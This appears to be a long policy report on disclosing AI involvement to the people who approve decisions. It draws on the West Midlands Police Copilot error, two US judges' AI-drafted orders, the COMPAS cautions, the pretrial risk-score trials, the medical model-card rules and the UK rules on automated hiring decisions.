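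The payroll manager can't grade all 400 applicants, but could grade ten CVs without seeing the software's scores, five from the top of the ranking and five from further down. At five minutes each, this would take 50 minutes. If the manager gives a high grade to someone the software ranked 180th, both the CV and the reason for its score are worth checking.

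## A police report and two court orders that contained undisclosed AI text

Participants in most of those experiments knew that the advice came from AI. In 2025, a British chief constable and an American judge each had to answer for a document that staff had prepared partly with AI without telling them. A second American judge may not have been told either, but he hasn't said what his clerk told him. None of the documents concerned hiring, but inspectors, MPs and a US senator demanded explanations, so the public record is unusually detailed.

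### The match that Copilot invented

On 6 November 2025, the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham, and Maccabi fans were banned from attending. Birmingham City Council was responsible for the ban because it issues the ground's safety certificate. It acted on advice from its Safety Advisory Group, a panel that discusses the risks of large events, and the group relied mainly on West Midlands Police.

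British police split command of a big match among three levels. A gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander plans how to carry it out, and bronze commanders each run one part of the operation, such as intelligence.

On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Copilot produced a match against West Ham United that never took place. According to a letter to MPs from the chief constable at the time (Guildford, 2026), the manager emailed the results to the silver commander that day and presented them at the first gold meeting on 17 September. The silver commander noted the results in his plan. Seven weeks after the search, the match appeared in a report to the advisory group.

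By then, the group had made its decision. Cooke (2026) sets out the order of events in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter he wrote to the home secretary as chief inspector of constabulary. Police briefed the group orally on 7 and 16 October. After the second briefing, the group's chair advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi fans no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the chair asked for a written report so that the group could reconsider the issue on 24 October. In that report, the silver commander dated the West Ham match to 9 November 2023. The ban remained in place.

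Guildford twice told a committee of MPs that AI had played no part. Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026) reproduces his answers. On 1 December, he blamed "social media scraping" for the match and replied "not at all" when an MP asked whether the force had done an AI search. On 6 January, he said "We do not use AI" and explained that an officer had found the match on Google. He learned about the Copilot search three days later and corrected his evidence in a letter dated 12 January. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and by 16 January he had announced his retirement.

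### The report's other faults

The West Ham match can't explain the original ban. Cooke found that police did not mention it to the group on 16 October, and the report that contained it came eight days later.

Police had turned against admitting away fans largely because Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 led to serious disorder. Cooke concluded that the force's written account exaggerated both the disorder and the Maccabi fans' part in it. He listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and traced one, the West Ham match, to Copilot.

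People introduced some of the other errors. Police wrote that the Netherlands had deployed 5,000 officers, but the force's own records of a call with Dutch commanders put the number at about 2,000. The commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a different match, in Paris. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption". Police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, one person went into a canal, and he was a Maccabi supporter.

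Cooke attributed the exaggeration partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. He also found that some of the report had never passed through the force's intelligence unit, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in writing it. The officer who took notes during the call with the Dutch police typed them up as an email and threw away the originals. The force could have made all these mistakes without AI.

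AI may have affected more than the West Ham claim. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. AI-derived information appeared in a letter that the gold commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. According to Cooke, police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies at the meeting on 16 October, but he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

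Copilot might therefore have influenced the original decision, and its invented match was among the evidence when the group reconsidered. But police also had real reasons for concern. They expected large protests and had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were urging others to arm themselves before the match. No inquiry has established that the group would have decided differently without the AI material.

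Telling the group only that AI had contributed to the report would have dealt with some of its faults. A "Copilot" label beside the West Ham match would have given readers a reason to look it up, but the figure of 5,000 officers would have had no label, because no AI was involved. Naming the source of every claim would have exposed both, since the 5,000 figure would have been labelled "assumption", which should worry readers as much as "Copilot". It would have helped less with claims attributed to the Dutch police, which looked well sourced. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said on the call, because nobody recorded it and the accounts differ.

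### Who knew about the Copilot search

The intelligence manager knew that the West Ham match had come from Copilot, but it is less clear whether the silver commander did. He received the search results by email, and Guildford doesn't say whether the email mentioned Copilot. The manager also told the officers at the gold meeting on 17 September about the match, but may not have told them how it was found.

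The Home Affairs Committee concluded that nobody had told Guildford about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January, so he had not misled MPs intentionally. Others in the force knew by then. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. It still criticised Guildford for a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because MPs had asked him about AI on 1 December and he had five weeks to find out.

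Guildford's answers show the limits of relying on the person in charge to ask questions. He gave MPs two explanations, first social media and then Google, and said he was passing on what others had told him. Both explanations were wrong, though the second may have arisen because a football officer had also searched Google. In Bovens's terms, the MPs were a forum demanding an account, and Guildford could not give a true one because the information had not reached him from those below him.

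Cooke's inspectors learned more by speaking to more people. Guildford told them, too, that the force had not used AI for the report, but another interviewee said the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". A chief constable can't interview 20 people about every report, so each report needs to state where its information came from.

At least one senior officer knew about Copilot. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, reports that an assistant chief constable discussed it with an ethics panel on 17 September, the same day as the first gold meeting. He said the force already had a policy on who could use Copilot and for what. But senior officers could know that the force had Copilot without knowing that this report depended on it.

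Neither Cooke nor the MPs describe anyone telling the advisory group about Copilot. Of everyone involved, the group was most like the payroll manager, because it could reject the police recommendation and others would hold it responsible if it didn't. The elected police and crime commissioner told MPs that the group was accountable for the ban and that this was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". Yet nearly everything the group knew about the risk came from the police.

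How hard the group should have pushed back is debatable. Cooke thought the force had argued so emphatically and sent so many senior officers to the meetings that members had "little or no option" but to agree. The MPs were less sympathetic, noting that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record and that the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it later had to ask for more. Disclosure might have made it easier to challenge the police. A council official may hesitate to question a senior officer's judgement about disorder, but asking for the original source of something Copilot produced is routine.

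The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates police in England and Wales, opened an investigation on 19 January 2026. In an update on 26 August, the IOPC (2026) said it had told Guildford, three officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It also thinks Guildford may have failed to ensure that the report to the advisory group was scrutinised enough. The investigation covers a person who allegedly used AI and the chief who had to answer for the result. At the time of the update, the IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

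The update describes the briefing of 24 October as having "underpinned" the ban. On Cooke's timeline, the group had first imposed the ban eight days earlier, so the briefing could have underpinned only the decision to keep it.

### Two drafts released before review

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit over the drug company CorMedix's statements to investors. According to the ABA Journal, the opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. A lawyer for CorMedix wrote to Neals about the errors three weeks later, and he withdrew the opinion the next day. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* notes that his corrected opinion, in late August, reached the same result.

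Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in Mississippi had a similar problem with an order of 20 July that temporarily stopped the state from enforcing a ban on diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in its public schools. Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025) reports that the order named plaintiffs and defendants who had nothing to do with the case and misquoted the state law. Wingate replaced it three days later, after the state's lawyers asked for a correction, and in August he described the errors as "clerical".

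Both judges gave fuller explanations in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them whether their staff had used AI. Neals (2025) wrote that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research "without disclosure". This broke the rules of both his chambers and the student's law school. Until then, Neals had given his rule only verbally.

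Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draw together public information from the case file and help draft the order. He didn't say whether he had known about this or whether the clerk had hidden it from him, and he didn't mention any rule against it. He said he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct, which could mean the use of Perplexity, the release of an unchecked draft, or both. The public learned about the AI in October, but it is unclear whether Wingate learned about it before the parties did.

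Both judges mainly blamed the errors on someone filing the wrong document. Drafts in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check, before staff enter them on the docket, the court's official record of a case. Both times, someone filed an early draft that had not been through that review. The people who used the AI had also missed its mistakes, so non-disclosure was one failure among several.

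Neither letter states whether the judge read the draft before its release. If he hadn't, telling him about the AI might have changed nothing, because he would have had no chance to act on it. A warning on the draft itself might have helped more, because someone about to file a document marked "ChatGPT research, not yet checked" would probably have stopped to ask whether it was final.

The courts' central administration sent judges and their staff interim guidance on AI on 31 July, after both orders. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance recommends that users verify everything AI produces and "consider" whether to disclose its use, and to whom. This is much weaker than requiring formal notice to the judge, because an intern could follow the advice on disclosure and still decide not to tell the judge.

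### Which remedies would have worked without disclosure

The police and both judges changed their practices afterwards. Some changes depend on staff admitting they used AI, while others would catch an error regardless of who or what made it.

| Remedy | Adopted by | Would it work if staff kept quiet about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Written ban on generative AI for research and drafting | Neals | Only if staff obey it |
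| Switching off Copilot | West Midlands Police | For Copilot, but not for other AI tools |
| Review of every draft by a second law clerk | Wingate | Yes, if nobody can file a draft without it |
| Printed copies of all cited cases | Wingate | Yes, for mistakes about those cases |

A written ban is clearer than a verbal one, but a lack of clarity may not have been the problem in Neals's chambers, since the intern was also breaking the law school's strict policy. A ban can also make disclosure less likely. Recruiters may keep quiet about using AI because they fear seeming lazy or incompetent, and an intern who disclosed it under a ban would also be admitting to misconduct. A judge who assumes staff are obeying the ban may see less reason to look for AI errors.

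It is also hard to say exactly what a ban covers. Neals prohibits drafting with generative AI but distinguishes it from using ordinary research tools that now have AI built in. Both judges disclosed that even their citation-checking software contains AI, though their clerks verify its results.

Scott Green, who took over from Guildford as acting chief constable, cut off the force's access to Copilot on his first day. The JC reports that he suspended it "until further notice" and promised force-wide training. If the force had done this before 5 September, the intelligence manager could not have run that search, but could still have used another chatbot or relied on an AI summary at the top of a page of search results. Briefly's *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence*, a news digest, quotes Green as saying that the force will use Copilot again once it has broader policy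 and guidelines. When it does, officers will again need to know which parts of a report came from Copilot.

Wingate's second clerk doesn't need to know about AI to find its mistakes if they compare the draft with its sources, but they must do this for every draft, including those by colleagues they trust. The new review is mandatory and takes place before a draft reaches the judge. But both chambers already had several levels of review, and drafts got past them. The same could happen again unless something physically prevents staff from filing an unreviewed draft.

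Printing the cited cases is the simplest of the four remedies. Wingate's staff now print them from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach them to the final draft. A clerk can't print a case that doesn't exist, and anyone who reads the printout can see whether it contains a quotation. This would have helped catch the errors in Neals's opinion, which misquoted earlier decisions and got their outcomes wrong. It would have done little to catch the errors in Wingate's own order, which named the wrong parties and misquoted a state law. For those, the clerk would also have to attach the list of parties and the text of the law.

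The police could have applied the same idea by attaching evidence for each claim in the report. Nobody could have supplied a match record for West Ham against Maccabi, or a document showing 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. Links from an interview summary to the transcript would work the same way, whether the recruiter or the software wrote the summary.

Checking every claim takes time, though. Guildford described the police report as eight or nine pages long. If it contained 60 factual claims and each took ten minutes to trace, a full check would take ten hours. That seems reasonable for an exceptional ban and a match that cost an estimated £2 million to police. Few managers would spend that long on three interview summaries, so knowing which passages came from AI would still help them decide where to start. However, the police report shows that the other passages may be wrong too.

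Attached sources also can't show what a document leaves out. If ChatGPT had missed an important case, the printouts in Neals's chambers could all have been accurate without showing the omission. Similarly, the payroll manager could have perfect evidence for every claim about the three finalists and still know nothing about the applicants whose CVs nobody read.

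## Required notices to judges and clinicians about software advice

Judge Neals did not know that ChatGPT had supplied some of the research behind his opinion. Judges who receive a computer-generated risk score usually know that software is advising them, as do clinicians who see an alert from a predictive tool. Two American rules required that they also get information about the software's limits. Wisconsin's highest court required written cautions for sentencing judges. A federal rule gave users of medical-records software access to dozens of facts about each predictive tool, until the government decided in October 2026 to remove the requirement.

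### The risk score in Eric Loomis's file

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, saying he had only driven the car afterwards, and pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, two of the less serious charges. The judge ordered a pre-sentence report, in which a corrections official describes an offender's background. The report came with a score from COMPAS, a program that uses a person's criminal record and an interview to estimate how likely they are to reoffend.

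COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its bar charts, which cover reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Northpointe, which made the program, treated the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it weighed his answers.

The report already contained a caution against using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The judge, Scott Horne, nevertheless cited the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, which may be true but is impossible to check.

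Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, for three reasons. The formula was secret, so he could not check its accuracy. He had a right to a sentence based on his own case, but the score also reflected how groups of similar people had behaved. Finally, COMPAS took his gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected Loomis's appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could verify the answers and records that went into his risk score, that a judge remained free to disagree with the score, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne, the sentencing judge, relied on his gender.

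But the justices restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether someone could live safely in the community under supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The justices also required written cautions in every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The official who prepares the report must include them, so a judge receives them without asking.

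### Five cautions and their uses

The court listed the cautions but did not say what a judge should do with each one, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Caution | What a judge can do with it |
|---|---|
| The developer has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores. | Check the answers and criminal record behind the score, since nobody in court can check the formula. |
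| The scores rely on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person. | Look for evidence about this defendant before treating them as dangerous. |
| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment. | Ask whether a Wisconsin study now exists, and be less certain about the score until one does. |
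| Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk. | Check whether the rest of a minority defendant's file supports a high score. |
| The developer designed COMPAS for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. | Use the score to help choose treatment or supervision conditions. |

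The scores can still be useful despite the caution about group data. Suppose 60 of every 100 people with Loomis's scores go on to reoffend. That figure would help a corrections department decide how many supervision officers it needs. But a judge with one of those 100 people in court can't tell from the score whether that person is among the 60 or the 40.

The justices expected the list of cautions to change. For example, if researchers validated COMPAS for Wisconsin, officials could drop the caution about the lack of a Wisconsin validation or replace it with the results.

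### How far to discount a score

The main criticism of the cautions is that a judge can't work out from them how far to discount a particular score. The caution about minority offenders is an example. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the court cited ProPublica's own investigation of COMPAS, which had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true because they concern different measures. If a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10, the judge can't tell from "some studies have raised questions" whether to treat the score as lower, or by how much.

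The wording is also the same for every defendant, so someone with one old conviction gets the same cautions as someone with 20 recent ones, even if the score is much more reliable for one of them. A judge who has read the same paragraph in hundreds of reports may well stop reading it.

The justices themselves had trouble understanding COMPAS. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. A trial judge with a full caseload and a paragraph of warnings is unlikely to understand it better than the state's highest court did after a hearing devoted to the subject.

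The best reply is that judges don't need to know how much to discount the score if they may not base the sentence on it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a court may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Abrahamson wanted judges to give a meaningful explanation of their reasoning on the record whenever they consider such a tool. An appeal court could then examine the other reasons for the sentence without knowing anything about the formula. Any exact discount would also have been a guess in 2016, because there was no Wisconsin validation study to draw on.

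This reply is strong legally but weaker as psychology. A judge who has seen "high risk" on three charts may read the rest of the file in that light, and then list other reasons in good faith. The pathology experts who moved halfway towards an AI's estimate had recorded their own estimates first, which a sentencing judge doesn't do. Loomis's case also shows that a caution may change little by itself, since Horne had one in the report and cited the score anyway. Requiring independent reasons probably does more than the warnings, but readers still can't tell whether the judge would have found those reasons persuasive without the score.

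### Judges with and without a score

Randomised trials in real courts have tested whether giving judges a score changes their decisions. The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges use shortly after an arrest rather than at sentencing.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit, and cash bail. In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff numbered each case as it arrived and calculated the PSA for all of them, but the judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. Assignment ran for 30 months, from 2017 to 2019, and the analysis covered 1,891 cases.

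The PSA uses nine factors, mostly prior convictions and missed court dates, and age is the only demographic one. It rates the risks of failing to appear in court and of committing a new crime on six-point scales, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A separate framework combines these scores with other considerations into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, change or ignore.

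Giving judges the PSA had little overall effect on their decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the PSA did not make judges more accurate at reserving cash bail for people who would otherwise have missed court or committed a new crime. It also found that following the algorithm's recommendations without a judge would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made.

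This contrasts sharply with the hiring experiments in which participants mostly copied biased AI advice. One likely reason is that judges without the PSA could still see much of the same criminal history, so the score added little new information. Someone choosing between four equally good CVs has no similar alternative to the AI's advice.

The trial could have missed a small effect. With roughly 945 cases in each group, a simple comparison of how often judges chose a signature bond has a margin of error of up to about 4.5 percentage points. The same judges also handled cases with and without scores. A judge who learned from the PSA to look for missed court dates might have started doing so in cases without scores too, which would make the two groups look more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate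 how features of a trial's design can bias decision-makers and alter the measured effect.

*Triage Score* (2026) describes a second trial, in four Utah counties. Judges there decided alone from files in an online system, without a live hearing, which is closer to how a manager reads a shortlist. The researchers randomised by defendant, so judges received the PSA for all of a person's arrests or for none.

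Both trials tested the effect of giving judges a score, but neither compared a score with a warning to the same score without one, so they can't show whether the *Loomis* cautions work. A court could find out by adding a third group to the Dane County design, so that judges receive no score, a score alone, or a score with the cautions. If the cautions worked as intended, judges who received them would follow unreliable scores less often than judges who received the score alone, while still using the reliable ones. If they followed all scores a little less, the cautions would only have made them more suspicious of scores in general.

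Interviews help explain why a score might change judges' decisions so little. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), eight sitting state judges thought aloud while making pretrial decisions with the PSA. They looked first at the charge and whether the case involved violence. One gave the assessment "a glance" but was more interested in the individual risk factors. Another deferred to the recommendation when the scores were very high or very low.

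The researchers also showed the judges how the recommendation would have changed if the defendant's record had been slightly different. At first, some judges thought these changes were real. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. They were more interested in facts about the defendant than in how the tool behaved.

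### Thirty-one facts about a sepsis alert

Hospitals use predictive tools to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or is likely to be readmitted. These tools are often built into the software that holds patients' records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal agency, certifies such software. Certification is formally voluntary, but providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

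Under a rule known as HTI-1, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to give its users 31 "source attributes", or facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the policy, summarises them:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patient population, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
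- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

People in the industry call this a model card. The requirement took effect in January 2025.

The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health-technology association HIMSS, explains that software could display the information directly, let clinicians drill down to it, or link to it elsewhere, as long as it was in plain language. Suppose an alert warns a doctor that a 15-year-old may have sepsis. If the doctor follows the link and sees that the developer trained and tested the tool only on adults, they have a specific reason to give the alert less weight, which a general notice that "predictions may be inaccurate" would not provide.

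The doctor first has to know that the link exists. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encourages clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" This suggests that ONC did not expect every clinician to find the attributes unaided.

The information could also be out of date or incomplete. ONC's *Decision support interventions* limits the developer's duty to tools it supplies as part of the certified product, regardless of who built them. Hospitals could write or edit the attributes themselves, and according to an ONC explainer (2024), developers were not responsible for the accuracy of those changes. A clinician who used an edited entry therefore relied on whoever at the hospital had last updated it.

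There is little evidence on how often people used the attributes. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports developers' claim that most clinical users did not engage with them. Developers had to pay for compliance, so it was in their interest for the requirement to look useless, but the claim is believable. A nurse who received 20 alerts in a shift and spent three minutes on the attributes for each one would spend an hour on them.

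Low use is also hard to interpret, because the attributes describe the tool and so are the same for every patient. A clinician who sees 2,000 sepsis alerts in a year and reads the attributes carefully once may have learned everything useful in them, but will have opened them for only 0.05% of alerts.

### Why the government removed the requirement

In December 2025, officials proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model-card requirements. The proposal also covered many unrelated parts of certification and drew more than 6,400 public comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked the government to leave the requirements for decision-support software unchanged.

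The government went ahead with the change and published ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. The rule keeps 20 of the 34 certification criteria that officials had originally planned to remove, but it does not keep the source attributes requirements. From 28 December 2026, developers no longer have to provide source attributes or let users view and edit them, and a related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools also ends. Developers may still offer the information voluntarily.

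ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. The government estimates that HTI-5 will save about $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and doesn't separate out the cost of the source attributes.

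According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of those who commented on the removal of the attributes opposed it, and some argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind because the attributes were mainly for the hospital teams that buy software, govern its use and oversee safety. A committee could ask for them before a tool went live and later compare the developer's claims with the tool's performance. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of the tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

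Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would now have to vet AI themselves. A hospital can still demand the same facts in its contract, but a small one may have little bargaining power with a large vendor. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

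Both sides may be right about different readers, since clinicians can ignore a model card that a purchasing committee studies closely. To judge whether the requirement was worth its cost, officials would need to know how often hospitals rejected or restricted a tool because of information in its attributes. The share of clinicians who clicked on a link doesn't measure this.

### A caution on the page or facts behind a link

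Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score includes the cautions, which take about a minute to read. However, they are too general to direct a judge to a problem in a particular case. Source attributes could be specific enough to do that, as in the example of the 15-year-old, but only for someone who had a reason and the time to look at them.

Neither provides a record of the individual case. In Brännström and colleagues' terms, both improve structural knowledge but not operational access. The judges who thought aloud, by contrast, looked first at the defendant's charge and record.

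The simplest version of the Wisconsin approach for hiring managers would be a line on every shortlist saying, "Software helped select these candidates and may make mistakes." This would inform managers whose recruiters would otherwise not mention the software, but it would tell them nothing specific to the vacancy they are filling.

A limit on how managers use the list would be more helpful, such as "Do not use the order of this list to choose between finalists." Managers can follow that instruction without knowing how accurate the ranking is. An employer could also adopt the court's requirement for independent reasons and ask managers to justify their choice from the interviews and CVs alone.

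That would still protect only the finalists, whereas a judge has every defendant's file, whatever COMPAS makes of them.

Providing facts only on request would suit managers even less than clinicians. A manager who hires once a year has little reason to study 31 facts about a tool they never open. HR staff can read them once, before buying the tool, and the recruiter can pass on whatever matters for a particular vacancy. For example, if the vendor had tested its ranking only on sales jobs, the recruiter should tell the payroll manager so when sending the shortlist, rather than leave it behind a link.

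A record of past corrections can be more useful than either approach. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, has been testing AI that screens requests for treatment. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved 22 of every 38 requests it had not, or about 58%. A reviewer who knows this has good reason to examine every request the AI doesn't approve. The payroll recruiter's sample of 50 unread CVs would give the manager a comparable figure for the people the ranking left out.

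## What the law requires a reviewer of AI-assisted hiring to know

The main rules on AI in hiring in the UK, the EU, California, Colorado and New York City do not expressly require anyone to tell the approving manager that AI shaped a shortlist. By contrast, Wisconsin's highest court ordered officials to include written cautions with every COMPAS recidivism risk score they give to judges.

Most of these rules require employers to inform applicants rather than managers. Several also describe what a human reviewer has to know, so an employer that uses the manager as the reviewer must tell the manager about the AI. But the employer can usually choose another reviewer, such as the recruiter.

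### UK employers who thought a person was deciding

UK data protection law gives applicants extra rights when software makes a decision rather than supporting a person's decision. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for its report *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, according to the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*.

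These employers generally required hiring managers to review the tools' scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select candidates for the next stage. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers. It concluded that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

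In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of their answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO regards these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made each one.

That manager knew about the software and still left most of the work to it, much like the participants in the hiring experiments. The ICO's examples don't cover the payroll manager's situation, in which the approver has never seen a score and may not know that scores exist.

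The ICO's evidence is limited because employers spoke to it voluntarily, between March 2025 and January 2026, and it did not audit or investigate them. It doesn't say how many of the 30 or so employers fell short, and it looked at their procedures rather than at what happened to applicants. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more confident about their compliance, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

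### Why unread applications count as automated decisions

The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a vacancy much like the payroll one. A tool gives each applicant a "fit" score and automatically emails a rejection to anyone below a pass mark. It ranks the rest, and hiring managers interview the highest scorers. A manager then manually rejects the others without considering every application.

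The ICO treats both groups of rejections as solely automated. A person sent the rejections in the second group, but only the score separated those applicants from the ones who got an interview. Decisions about applicants whom managers interviewed face to face are not solely automated. One vacancy can therefore include both kinds of decision, and successful applicants are the most likely to have had a person consider them.

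On this view, software decided against 235 (about 90%) of the 260 applicants it ranked for the payroll job. The recruiter read the other 25 CVs. The manager's choice between the three finalists also counts as a human decision, because the manager interviewed them. The ICO's example does not make this depend on whether the manager knew how the finalists had been selected.

The 140 applicants without the certificate fall into a different category. The ICO's *Key findings* calls yes-or-no screening questions "kill questions" and doesn't treat their results as decisions, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone. That makes sense for a question about the right to work in the UK. But the ICO assumes in its example that a person set the questions and the required answers. Here, an AI draft introduced the payroll certificate requirement and the recruiter left it in.

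An employer could argue that she adopted the rule by leaving it in. If so, the rules on automated decisions would not protect these 140 people.

The ICO says employers can comply either by making sure a person is meaningfully involved in every decision about every candidate, or by accepting that some decisions are automated and applying legal safeguards. Involving a person in every decision takes a lot of time. If reading a CV takes five minutes, the payroll recruiter would need nearly 20 more hours to read the other 235. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. If all of them met the basic requirements, reading them at the same pace would take one person 833 hours, or more than 20 working weeks.

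Sampling doesn't satisfy this requirement. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making, explains that occasional spot checks are insufficient because some decisions never receive one. If the recruiter read 50 of the 235 unread CVs, software would still have decided the other 185. An employer should still sample CVs to help the manager judge the ranking, even though this doesn't change the legal position.

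Employers who choose the safeguards must tell applicants about the automated decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result, but don't have to tell the manager anything.

### What changed in UK law in February 2026

The UK kept its own version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced new rules on automated decisions into the UK version, and these took effect on 5 February 2026.

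The ICO's older draft, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, describes the law before the change. In one example, an IT company tests applicants' programming skills. If the company used the scores to eliminate half of the applicants without a person considering their overall performance, it broke the law unless the applicants had given explicit consent or the decision was necessary for a contract or authorised by law.

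The same company can now usually do this if it applies the safeguards. The old restrictions remain only for decisions based partly or entirely on "special category" data, which includes information about health and ethnicity. Employers therefore have less legal reason to have an informed person review each rejection. Dropping that review may be more honest than pretending someone considered every application, but a manager could then approve finalists from a process in which software lawfully rejected nearly everyone else.

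The new Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated when "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article doesn't list what a reviewer must know, but under the draft guidance they should be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". They should also consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the decision, and use that authority before the employer applies the decision to anyone.

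A manager who doesn't know there is a system can't understand its limitations. So if the payroll company wanted to rely on the manager's approval to show that a person had been involved in the ranking, it would have to disclose the ranking to the manager. It would have to do this early enough for the manager to review the ranking before the other applicants received their rejections, because a later review wouldn't count.

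But the company could rely on the recruiter. She knows that the software ranked the applicants, and she can read their CVs and move someone up the list. If she reviewed all 260 applicants properly, the screening stage would have meaningful human involvement, and the manager could still receive three names with no mention of AI. The ICO requires human involvement at each stage, but a person at one stage doesn't have to tell the person at the next what the software did.

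Machine-written interview summaries get even less attention. *What is ADM?* (2026), another chapter of the ICO's draft, gives a meeting summary as an example of AI use that would mostly fall outside the rules, because it is unlikely to affect anyone significantly. The comparison is imperfect, since a bad summary of a job interview could lead to a finalist being rejected. Even then, a person would make the decision, and the employer would probably have no duty to tell the decision-maker who or what wrote the summary.

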